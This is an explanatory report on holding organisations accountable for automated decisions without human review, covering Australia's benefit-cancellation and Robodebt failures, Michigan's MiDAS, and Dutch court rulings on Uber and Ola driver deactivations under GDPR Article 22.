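# Holding people to account for decisions that automated systems make without human review

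## What accountability requires when no person reviews each decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person or transaction that takes effect without a human judging the case first. Benefit agencies use software to stop payments, and ride-hailing companies use it to suspend drivers, employers to reject applicants, social networks to remove posts and trading firms to buy and sell securities. More recently, AI agents have also begun to make such decisions. These are systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out many steps, such as browsing, running code or submitting forms, sometimes on someone else's computers. People often call such systems autonomous, which here means only that they act without approval at each step.

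The organisation that puts a system to use, its deployer, delegates authority to it, much as a minister delegates authority to a civil servant. A court or a complaints body can ask the civil servant why she refused a claim. If software refused the claim, they have to question the people who wrote the rule, built the system, put it to use or monitored its results, and it is often unclear which of them must answer.

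### One cancelled payment, from rule to effect

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how little can separate a decision that involves a person from one that doesn't. Since 2018 the framework has tied unemployment payments to tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which examines complaints about federal agencies, investigated the framework and described the process in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After five demerits and two checks on whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements, the person enters the "Penalty Zone". There the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third ends the payment, with a four-week wait before the person can get it back. At the third failure, an officer of Services Australia,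 the agency that pays benefits, considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer decides there was none and records the failure, the computer system immediately cancels the payment.

Until April 2022 this sequence matched the statute, under which the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment once the excuse had failed. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so from that date someone had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to each person's particular failure. The papers that accompanied the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. Nobody changed the software, and it went on cancelling payments as officers recorded failures. In all, 964 people lost their income support before the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused the cancellations on 4 July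 2024. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

A person could most obviously have stepped in between the officer's entry and the cancellation. A screen that held the payment until someone had answered the new question would have allowed this. There were also earlier chances to prevent the problem. While the bill was in draft, DEWR's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the subject as "critically important". DEWR replied within days that the bill would support existing processes and not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concern. Testing was another chance, but DEWR's tests compared the software with the department's own business rules, and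 the Ombudsman could not establish that they compared it with the law. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR took too long to stop the cancellations once it had identified the problem.

The drafters, the testers and the head of the department could each have protected all 964 job seekers, whereas an officer reviewing individual decisions could have protected them only one at a time.

### Bovens's definition, and why a log or a named human falls short of it

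*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that recent writing on algorithmic systems draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens was concerned with the European Union, where everybody favoured accountability but it was hard to establish whether a given agency was subject to any. He therefore defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

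Some scholars would drop the last condition and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition includes ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress, usually because a parliament or a minister acts on their findings. The Australian case fits this pattern. DEWR and Services Australia had to explain themselves to the Ombudsman, who judged their conduct contrary to law and made recommendations. After his second report, in December 2025, DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department.

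A log alone is not enough for accountability. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which applies Bovens's model to software, adds that the actor's information must be good enough for the forum to deliberate on and to impose consequences. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for signs of this in 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Records of what an agent had done were clearly present in 37. Only 6 clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 described how to undo an effect, and 1 gave affected people a way to challenge it. One person coded the documents, the sample was hand-picked, and the counts cover only controls described in public, so more may exist. Still, the imbalance is large, and it is easy to explain, since developers keep traces to find bugs. A passenger whose booking an agent has cancelled may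 never see the trace or know that an agent was involved.

Naming a responsible human does not ensure human judgment either. Australian social security law lets DEWR's Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions and deems those decisions to be the Secretary's own, even if neither the Secretary nor anyone else has judged the case.

Nor is it enough that a real person handles every file. In August 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began a wide search for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad, using travel data from the Home Office. The data recorded intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like emigration. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in Britain. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout. HMRC used temporary staff instead, decided that the payroll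 check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension of payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an inquiry by the body that examines public spending for Parliament, gives the result: 23,794 suspensions, of which HMRC later confirmed 59% as eligible claims. (HMRC had by then begun to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably lowered the standard of proof, so the true share may be somewhat smaller.)

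HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension. If so, HMRC's process fell outside the definition of an automated decision but caused much the same harm. Review counts as meaningful human involvement only when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. HMRC's temporary staff lacked the information and, on HMRC's own assessment, the competence to interpret it. The Australian officers had authority from Parliament but no occasion to use it under their system. Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

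### Five mechanisms, by when they act

Accountability for automated decisions rests in practice on five mechanisms, each of which acts at a different moment.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Before the system decides anything | Someone must translate the law into constraints that the software enforces, and update them when the law changes. |
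| Prior review | After the system's output, before the decision takes effect | The reviewer must have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. |
| Review on request | After the decision takes effect, if the affected person objects | The person must learn of the decision, understand its grounds and be able to afford the effort of objecting. |
| Audit | At intervals, across many decisions | The auditor needs access to the system and its results, and a standard that matches what the law demands. |
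| Liability | After harm | The injured person must be able to prove the harm and its cause against someone who can pay. |

In Bovens's terms, limits and prior review are forms of control, because they direct conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to explain it to a forum. Accountability in the strict sense applies to conduct that has already happened, but an actor who expects hard questions later has a reason to set better limits now.

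Santoro (2026), a professor of management, argues in the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that accountability should rest mainly on limits to what a system may do. By the time the human "in the loop" arrives, he argues, designers have already settled what the system optimises and who loses out as a result. He proposes limits on the objectives a system may pursue, the data it may use, the situations in which it may act alone, and how far its results may drift before it pauses. His main example is an invented city, which proves little. The Australian case gives him real support, because the fault lay in the design and the officer at the end of the process could not correct it. But the case also shows where limits are weak, because the software enforced its rule without fail even though the rule was wrong from April 2022. In the same Act, Parliament had ordered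 DEWR's Secretary to set digital protections for job seekers, including natural justice and freedom from bias. The Secretary had not done so when the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported more than three years later.

Prior review and review on request differ mostly in who has to wait while a case is settled. In HMRC's first rollout, it stopped the payment when it opened an enquiry, and the claimant then had to prove residence in Britain. Travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, and claimants who did not reply lost the benefit. Since March 2026 HMRC has asked first and given people at least a month to answer before it suspends anything, so an eligible family keeps its money while HMRC settles the dispute.

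Audits fail when the auditor tests a system against the wrong standard, as DEWR's testers did. The consultancy Deloitte completed a later review in June 2025, when the amended law was three years old. Deloitte found that the system's logic was inconsistent with both policy and legislative intent, and it could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced.

Liability is hard to assign when so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the organisation answerable as a whole. With purchased software, there may be two organisations, the developer and the deployer, and each can blame the other.

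### The arithmetic of prior review

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a competent person needs five minutes to judge each one, reviewing them all takes 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours. That requires about 104 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day, before any allowance for breaks, leave or second opinions. A deployer that hires ten reviewers instead can still record a human reviewer for every decision, but each reviewer has about 29 seconds per case.

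The deployer can also send only some cases to a person. If a rule selects 5% of the 10,000 cases, five or six reviewers are enough. The rule then determines which 9,500 people get no human review, so it needs its own limits and audits.

A large caseload does not always rule out human review, though. At five minutes each, an upfront payroll check of all 23,794 British claimants would have taken about 1,983 hours, a little more than a working year for one officer. Even at twenty minutes each, five officers could have finished within a year. In August 2025 HMRC lacked people able to do the check, and it chose to go ahead without them. The check would not have spared everyone, because payroll records contain nothing about the self-employed, for instance. When HMRC brought back a simplified version that autumn, 5,327 payments were automatically reinstated, whereas HMRC eventually found roughly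 14,000 claimants eligible. For its second rollout HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week, later 100. At 100 a week the original caseload would take more than four and a half years, which gives some idea of how much faster the first rollout was because it left the checking until last.

### The arithmetic of correction by appeal

Many deployers rely on contestation instead, meaning the affected person's challenge to a decision, with a real chance of having it changed. Human effort then goes only to disputed cases, which makes it far cheaper. How many errors it corrects depends on four quantities:

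Errors left standing = N × e × (1 − a × r)

Suppose an automated system makes 100,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong, which gives 2,000 errors. If 5% of the people wrongly treated appeal, there are 100 appeals. If 80% of those succeed, the appeals process corrects 80 errors and leaves the other 1,920 uncorrected.

An appeals body that upholds four out of five justified complaints is effective on the cases it hears, but too few wrongly treated people appeal (a is low). Even a perfect tribunal, with r at 100%, would correct only 100 of the 2,000 errors. To correct half of them at the original success rate, 62.5% of wrongly treated people would have to appeal. A small cut in the error rate, from 2% to 1.92%, would prevent as many errors as the whole appeals process corrects. The formula assumes that each successful appeal corrects only one case. Where every error has the same cause, a single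 challenge can expose it, and the deployer can then correct the rest, but only if someone requires it to look beyond the case under appeal.

Low numbers of appeals also mislead the people in charge. A manager in the example who sees 100 appeals from 100,000 decisions may infer that almost nothing went wrong. Similarly, in Britain, thousands of eligible families lost their Child Benefit payments, but HMRC noted to the National Audit Office that complaints about the benefit had not risen in those weeks. The problem showed up in telephone calls instead, and HMRC had handled over 22,500 of them by the following February.

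### Four measures for comparing cases

Systems as different as a benefits computer and a trading algorithm can be compared by who could stop them, how the affected person found out, how long correction took, and who bore the loss.

The power to stop a system has to cover every part that causes harm. DEWR's Secretary used that power in July 2024 but paused only one provision of the Act. The system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different provision, which the Secretary did not pause until 24 September.

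The share of people who appeal depends on the notice they receive. British claimants received a letter when their money stopped, so they at least knew there was something to dispute. Australian job seekers could see that their payments had stopped, but had little reason to suspect that the law now required a judgement nobody had made. Even the Ombudsman did not hear from DEWR that the decisions might be unlawful until late November 2024, almost five months after the pause.

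Correction was faster in Britain than in Australia. HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, though it could not calculate how long families had waited for their money on average. In Australia, the unlawful cancellations continued for 27 months. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) announced human decision-makers and money for compensation, with details of the scheme to follow in 2026.

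The person whose payment stops bears the cost first, and how much of it the deployer later takes on depends on who can prove a loss. DEWR plans to compensate the people most likely to have been harmed, and will consider whether they had found work or were receiving another government payment at the time. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. It estimates that its first rollout saved £60 million gross, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people.

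## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without a person checking them

The unlawful cancellations of 2022 to 2024 came a few years after a much larger failure in the same Australian agency. From 2015 to 2019 Services Australia, then called the Department of Human Services (DHS), used software to demand repayment of benefits from people who in many cases owed nothing, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimated that DHS had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Catherine Holmes led the inquiry that followed, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), gives slightly different totals: the government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

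### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, so that people get support when their earnings stop. The tax office held a less detailed figure, the total an employer had paid the person over a period, and employers could give that period as the whole financial year.

DHS's software compared the total income an employer had reported for a person with the income the person had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or failed to explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, often all 26 in the year. The system recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit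 DHS had paid.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and spend the other 13 on benefits with no income. Her employer would report A$26,000 for the year. Averaging would turn this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. On an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$175, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all. With the 10% penalty that DHS could add, she would be billed A$6,077.50 even though she owed nothing.

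She could also incur this debt by answering truthfully. DHS asked people to confirm the employer's total, and she did earn A$26,000 that year. The Commission found that DHS did not warn people who confirmed the figure that it would then average it.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and before Robodebt DHS had occasionally used it for such people, usually with their agreement. It goes wrong when earnings are irregular. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed to students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. DHS had its own evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of averaged debts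 differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. (That does not mean 95% of these people owed nothing, since some will have owed a different sum.)

### The checks that DHS removed

For years, DHS had matched its records against tax data only to identify cases to investigate. Each year, its officers chose about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific payment information. They could raise a debt only after these checks.

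Under Robodebt, DHS treated the tax figure as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it, and planned to process most cases from start to finish without an officer. It first targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. After the full launch in September 2016, DHS sent out 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

This reversed the burden of proof. An agency would ordinarily have to prove a debt it claims, but recipients now had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier. DHS's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients did not want a former employer to know that they had been on benefits. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to force people to respond online.

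Many never responded, often because DHS had written to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In pilots in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS had good reason to expect that most of the debts would be raised against people who had not responded. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

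DHS defended averaging as a "last resort", used only when people had passed up the chance to supply better information. The defence has some appeal, because an agency cannot leave every file open until the recipient answers. But under the law, the debt depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight, and an unanswered letter is no evidence of that. DHS could still have asked the employer, although this would have taken the staff time that the scheme was supposed to save.

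### Five years of legal warnings

Lawyers warned the government about averaging before the scheme began and repeatedly while it ran. The warnings went to DHS, which paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation. The table draws on the Commission's overview and the Attorney-General's Department summary; LSJ, a legal journal, dates the first advice to November 2014.

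| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | DSS's own lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. | DSS told DHS that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. |
| January 2017 | DHS's lawyers could produce only weak arguments for averaging. | DHS's chief counsel did not advise the department to seek an independent opinion. |
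| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS, in a draft, that the law did not permit averaging as DHS used it. | DSS paid the bill and never had the draft finalised. |
| March 2019 | The government's solicitors found no statutory basis for treating averaged income as proof of a debt. | DHS prepared to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, but took five months to send the brief. |
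| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. | The responsible minister learned of the opinion five weeks later. |

If the 2015 proposal had described averaging openly, Cabinet would have had to either drop the measure or ask Parliament to change the law. The change would have had to apply to several past years and cut entitlements people had already received. The Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

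The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office later exposed the unlawful cancellations, had a chance to stop Robodebt in early 2017, when he asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS first sent only a new opinion, written that January, which supported averaging as a last resort without citing a statute or a case. When he pressed for more, DSS sent the 2014 advice but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised how the system worked but concluded that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

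Lack of information only partly explains this failure. By the time he reported, the Ombudsman held both opinions and could see that they conflicted. He left out the question of legality, and did so again in 2019 after the head of DHS assured him that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Commission recommended a statutory duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations. This would make it harder to withhold a document, but an ombudsman would still have to be willing to publish an awkward conclusion.

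### Why successful appeals left the rule in place

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside DHS's decisions. Several of its members did so from 2016 onwards. In the most important ruling, on 8 March 2017, the law professor Terry Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He ordered DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A DHS lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal. DHS followed his orders in that case but continued to use income averaging in other cases.

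DHS could keep using averaging after losing at the tribunal's first tier because each ruling there settled only the debt in dispute. Some members still accepted averaging, and DHS took their disagreement as permission to continue. Applicants who won had no reason to appeal, so a ruling from the higher tier depended on the government, which chose not to seek one. In 2018 DSS discontinued an appeal against another adverse ruling. A legal officer had noted that the case would make the question of illegality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the scheme's first online phase. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and DHS did not tell other members about the cases it had lost. Each new applicant had to work out the same argument again, using a debt notice that did not explain the calculation.

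Conceding a case also cost DHS little. The average debt was about A$4,000, based on the figures in *Accountability and justice*. By giving up that sum to one person who had appealed, DHS could protect A$1.73 billion in claims against everybody else. A deployer has the same incentive whenever it applies one rule to many people and decides for itself which disputes reach a court that can rule on it, so it will tend to settle the cases it expects to lose.

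As is usual, few people appealed their Robodebt debts. Tribunal members still identified the common cause of the errors, but nobody made the agency act on it. Holmes called the scheme a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression". She recommended that Services Australia tell senior officials about significant rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions of this kind.

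Later in 2017, the government did not renew Carney's appointment. Crikey presents his ruling as the reason, and reports that another member who had found flaws in the calculations in March was also gone by September. Carney never received an explanation. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but it does not prove a link, because the government was replacing many tribunal members in those years. Crikey also notes that the budget that created Robodebt ended funding for the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitored this area of law.

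### From the Federal Court to the second settlement

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton filed her case on 4 February 2019. Within days DHS recalculated her debt, and it later used other evidence to reduce the debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. Deanna Amato filed on 6 June. By the time her case reached its final stage, the government had the Solicitor-General's opinion and no arguable defence. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Soon afterwards the government settled with Amato and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Tribunal members had reached the same conclusion more than two and a half years earlier.

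Lawyers for recipients started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself, and the government then announced the refunds and write-offs. It settled the class action that November, and the Federal Court approved the terms in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes them as A$112 million in interest, including legal costs. So people got their money back with interest, but no compensation for the distress of being pursued.

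Evidence from the Royal Commission led Gordon Legal, the firm acting for the recipients, to appeal against the first settlement in September 2024. A year later, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million for the harm it had caused. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The court did so on 23 June 2026.

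Compensation goes only to eligible people who registered by 6 March 2026, or by 15 May if they had permission to register late. The government has therefore again made people's money depend on answering an official message about events long past, although this time it used post, email, text messages and online accounts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system's full launch.

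The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. The Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million but cost A$971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million. The second settlement roughly doubles that loss. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

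Attempts to hold individuals to account have produced conflicting results. The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS in 2015, knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people to other bodies, including six to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces the statement in which the anti-corruption commission argued that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction or grant a remedy.

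The anti-corruption body later took up the referrals after all, and in March 2026 it published a 445-page report based on private hearings with 39 witnesses. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article hostile to the outcome, says the report "all but exonerated" Morrison and Campbell. The second inquiry had a different question to decide, whether conduct was corrupt under a statute, and this may explain much of the difference between the two inquiries' findings. Because the hearings were closed, the public has less evidence for judging whether that explanation is right.

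### Michigan's MiDAS, and what staff involvement changed

Robodebt alone is not enough to establish how many errors human review would have prevented. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a fraud-detection system that the US state's unemployment agency introduced in 2013, seems to offer a more direct comparison. Some of its fraud findings were fully automated, while staff played a part in others. The state later reviewed both groups and concluded that most of the fully automated findings were wrong, and that the error rate was lower, but still high, where staff had been involved.

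The lower error rate among findings with staff involvement may mean that staff caught some of the system's mistakes, but it could also appear if they caught none. Suppose a system accuses 1,000 people on weak evidence, 900 of them innocent, and another 1,000 on better evidence, 400 of them innocent. If staff receive only the second group and approve every accusation, findings with staff involvement are wrong 40% of the time and purely automated findings 90% of the time, even though staff have changed nothing. A review of past findings does not by itself measure the effect of staff. To measure it, the agency would have had to assign cases to them at random, or at least compare cases that were alike at the outset.

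"Staff involvement" is also a loose category, covering anything from telephoning the claimant and requesting records to glancing at a screen and pressing a button. So although the Michigan reviews show that the involvement there left many people wrongly accused, they don't show how well careful, independent review would have worked.

Changes in the Australian scheme support the same conclusion. In 2015, before the online platform existed, DHS staff ran a manual version and still raised debts from the tax figure when people did not respond. In early 2017, under public pressure, the minister responsible for DHS had it add a manual step before any averaging. DHS still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations over the next three financial years. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, saw that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy.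 She told her superiors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017, but she had no authority to change the rule. The officers who had reviewed 20,000 files a year before Robodebt were better placed because they could demand records from an employer before anyone raised a debt.

### Australia's response and the disclosure duty

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in public services. Under this framework, affected people would have a clear path to review, and departments would explain their systems in plain language and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, at least in principle.

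More than three years later, neither the framework nor the audit body exists. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from Australia, says the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting on a framework in January 2025 and by November 2026 had given no date for a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision, explain the grounds for it and guarantee a right to request a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

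That month the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It called for compulsory audits, a public register of systems and an independent regulator. Its main example was a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The centre found that the tool regularly underestimates what people need, and that the assessors who meet them are not allowed to correct the result.

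From 10 December 2026, organisations bound by the Australian Privacy Principles, including federal agencies, must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something substantially and directly related to making one. According to Legal 500's practical guide, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the policy must state the kinds of personal information involved, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds they substantially inform. The duty can cover even a spreadsheet with formulas, and organisations that fail to comply may face civil penalties. They may leave out confidential commercial information if disclosing it could harm their commercial interests.

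The duty usefully covers decisions that programs only inform, so an organisation cannot escape it by adding a token human at the end. But a privacy policy only describes categories of decisions. According to the guide, the duty does not require an organisation to tell a person that a program decided her case, give reasons for the result or have a human review it. The privacy regulator suggests writing the policy so that people can ask for more information and challenge a decision, though its guidance is not strictly binding. The duty also does not require independent audits or published business rules, both of which the Commission had proposed. Because the duty generally falls on the organisation that arranges to use a program, it is poorly suited to AI agents that act on other people's systems, as in the Medicare portal incident of 2026.

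DHS could probably have met this duty in 2016 by stating that it used tax and income records to calculate welfare debts automatically. A recipient who read that statement would still not have known that DHS had spread her annual income evenly across the year, including fortnights in which she earned nothing, or that government lawyers had questioned whether this was lawful.

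## Uber's driver deactivations: enforcing a right to human review

Unlike Australia's new disclosure duty, European Union law includes a right to have a person look at one's case. This right has applied since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect. Uber drivers have tested it twice, in the Dutch courts and then through a complaint that led to a fine of almost €825 million. The complaint came from France, but Dutch authorities handled it because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

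### What Article 22 forbids and allows

The right is in Article 22, which some lawyers call the Kafka provision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks its main rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it is based on automated data processing, it is based only on that processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Ending a contract is a legal effect, and cutting off someone's earnings is a similarly significant one. The article is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, but in principle it works as a prohibition, so a company can't automate them and wait for someone to object.

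It has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards. Other articles of the GDPR require the company to tell people that it makes automated decisions about them and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

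Article 22 therefore normally requires human review before a decision takes effect. A company can wait for a person to request review only if an exception applies.

The word "solely" in the article leaves an obvious loophole. If a bank employee refuses a loan because an algorithm recommended it, the bank can argue that a person decided. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) cites guidance from European regulators under which a decision still counts as fully automated if employees only rubber-stamp it. The EU's Court of Justice later narrowed the loophole in another way, in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. But to apply the guidance, a court has to find out what the employees actually did, and the company holds most of the evidence.

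### What the Amsterdam courts made of Uber's reviewers

Four drivers went to court after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. In its messages to three of them, Uber did not say what they had allegedly done. Uber described a two-step process, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Software with dozens of rules first flagged possible fraud. Two members of a risk team then examined the case under internal protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. According to the Dutch firm De Clercq, both had to agree before Uber closed an account.

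On paper this is a stronger check than the one HMRC's temporary staff carried out, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted it as meaningful human intervention. The court did not examine any reviews, because Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven and the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its team. Because the court found that people had made the decisions, it also refused the drivers' request for information about the software's logic. But the drivers needed to know how Uber had reached its decisions to show that software had made them. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, objected to this burden of proof at the time.

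The same court ruled less favourably for Ola, a competitor of Uber. Ola's computers deducted money from drivers' pay when they classed a ride as invalid. The court held that this was an automated decision with a significant effect and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert and his co-authors believed it was the first time a European court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

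On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone at the company had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to reply. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the risk team worked from Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures showing that the team ever based a decision on a conversation with a temporarily blocked driver. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. The decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had broken Article 22.

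The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account. An interview is good evidence that a person took part in the decision, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer was free to disagree with the software. A person may also have considered the other three cases, even without an interview. The court based its judgment on what Uber could show about these drivers alone, so the judgment does not establish that all of Uber's reviews were symbolic.

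Uber could have resolved much of this doubt with one figure, the share of flagged drivers whom the risk team cleared. Clearing 30 drivers in every 100 would show that reviewers sometimes overrule the software, but if they clear none in 1,000, either the software makes no mistakes or the reviewers approve whatever it produces. A company that keeps records of its fraud cases can easily calculate this figure, and a regulator could routinely ask for it.

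### Daily penalties and the limits of an explanation

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions to the three drivers. Uber had argued that the details were trade secrets and that disclosing them would help fraudsters avoid detection. Ola had made a similar argument. The court held that withholding all information was disproportionate given what the drivers had lost, though it did not dismiss the companies' concern.

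Six months later two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, were back in the District Court because Uber had still not complied. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had sent them further information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already discounted, and nothing useful about the automated flags. Uber also tried again to argue that the decisions had not been automated. The judge held that Uber owed the drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and refused to cap the total.

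The judge found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. Uber had told him that a rule compared how many rides he completed with how many cancelled rides he collected a fee for, and that he had collected an unusual number of those fees in a short time. The driver wanted to know what ratio counted as fraud. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) quotes Uber as saying that publishing this figure would make fraud just below the line "childishly easy", and the judge agreed that the company could keep it secret for that reason.

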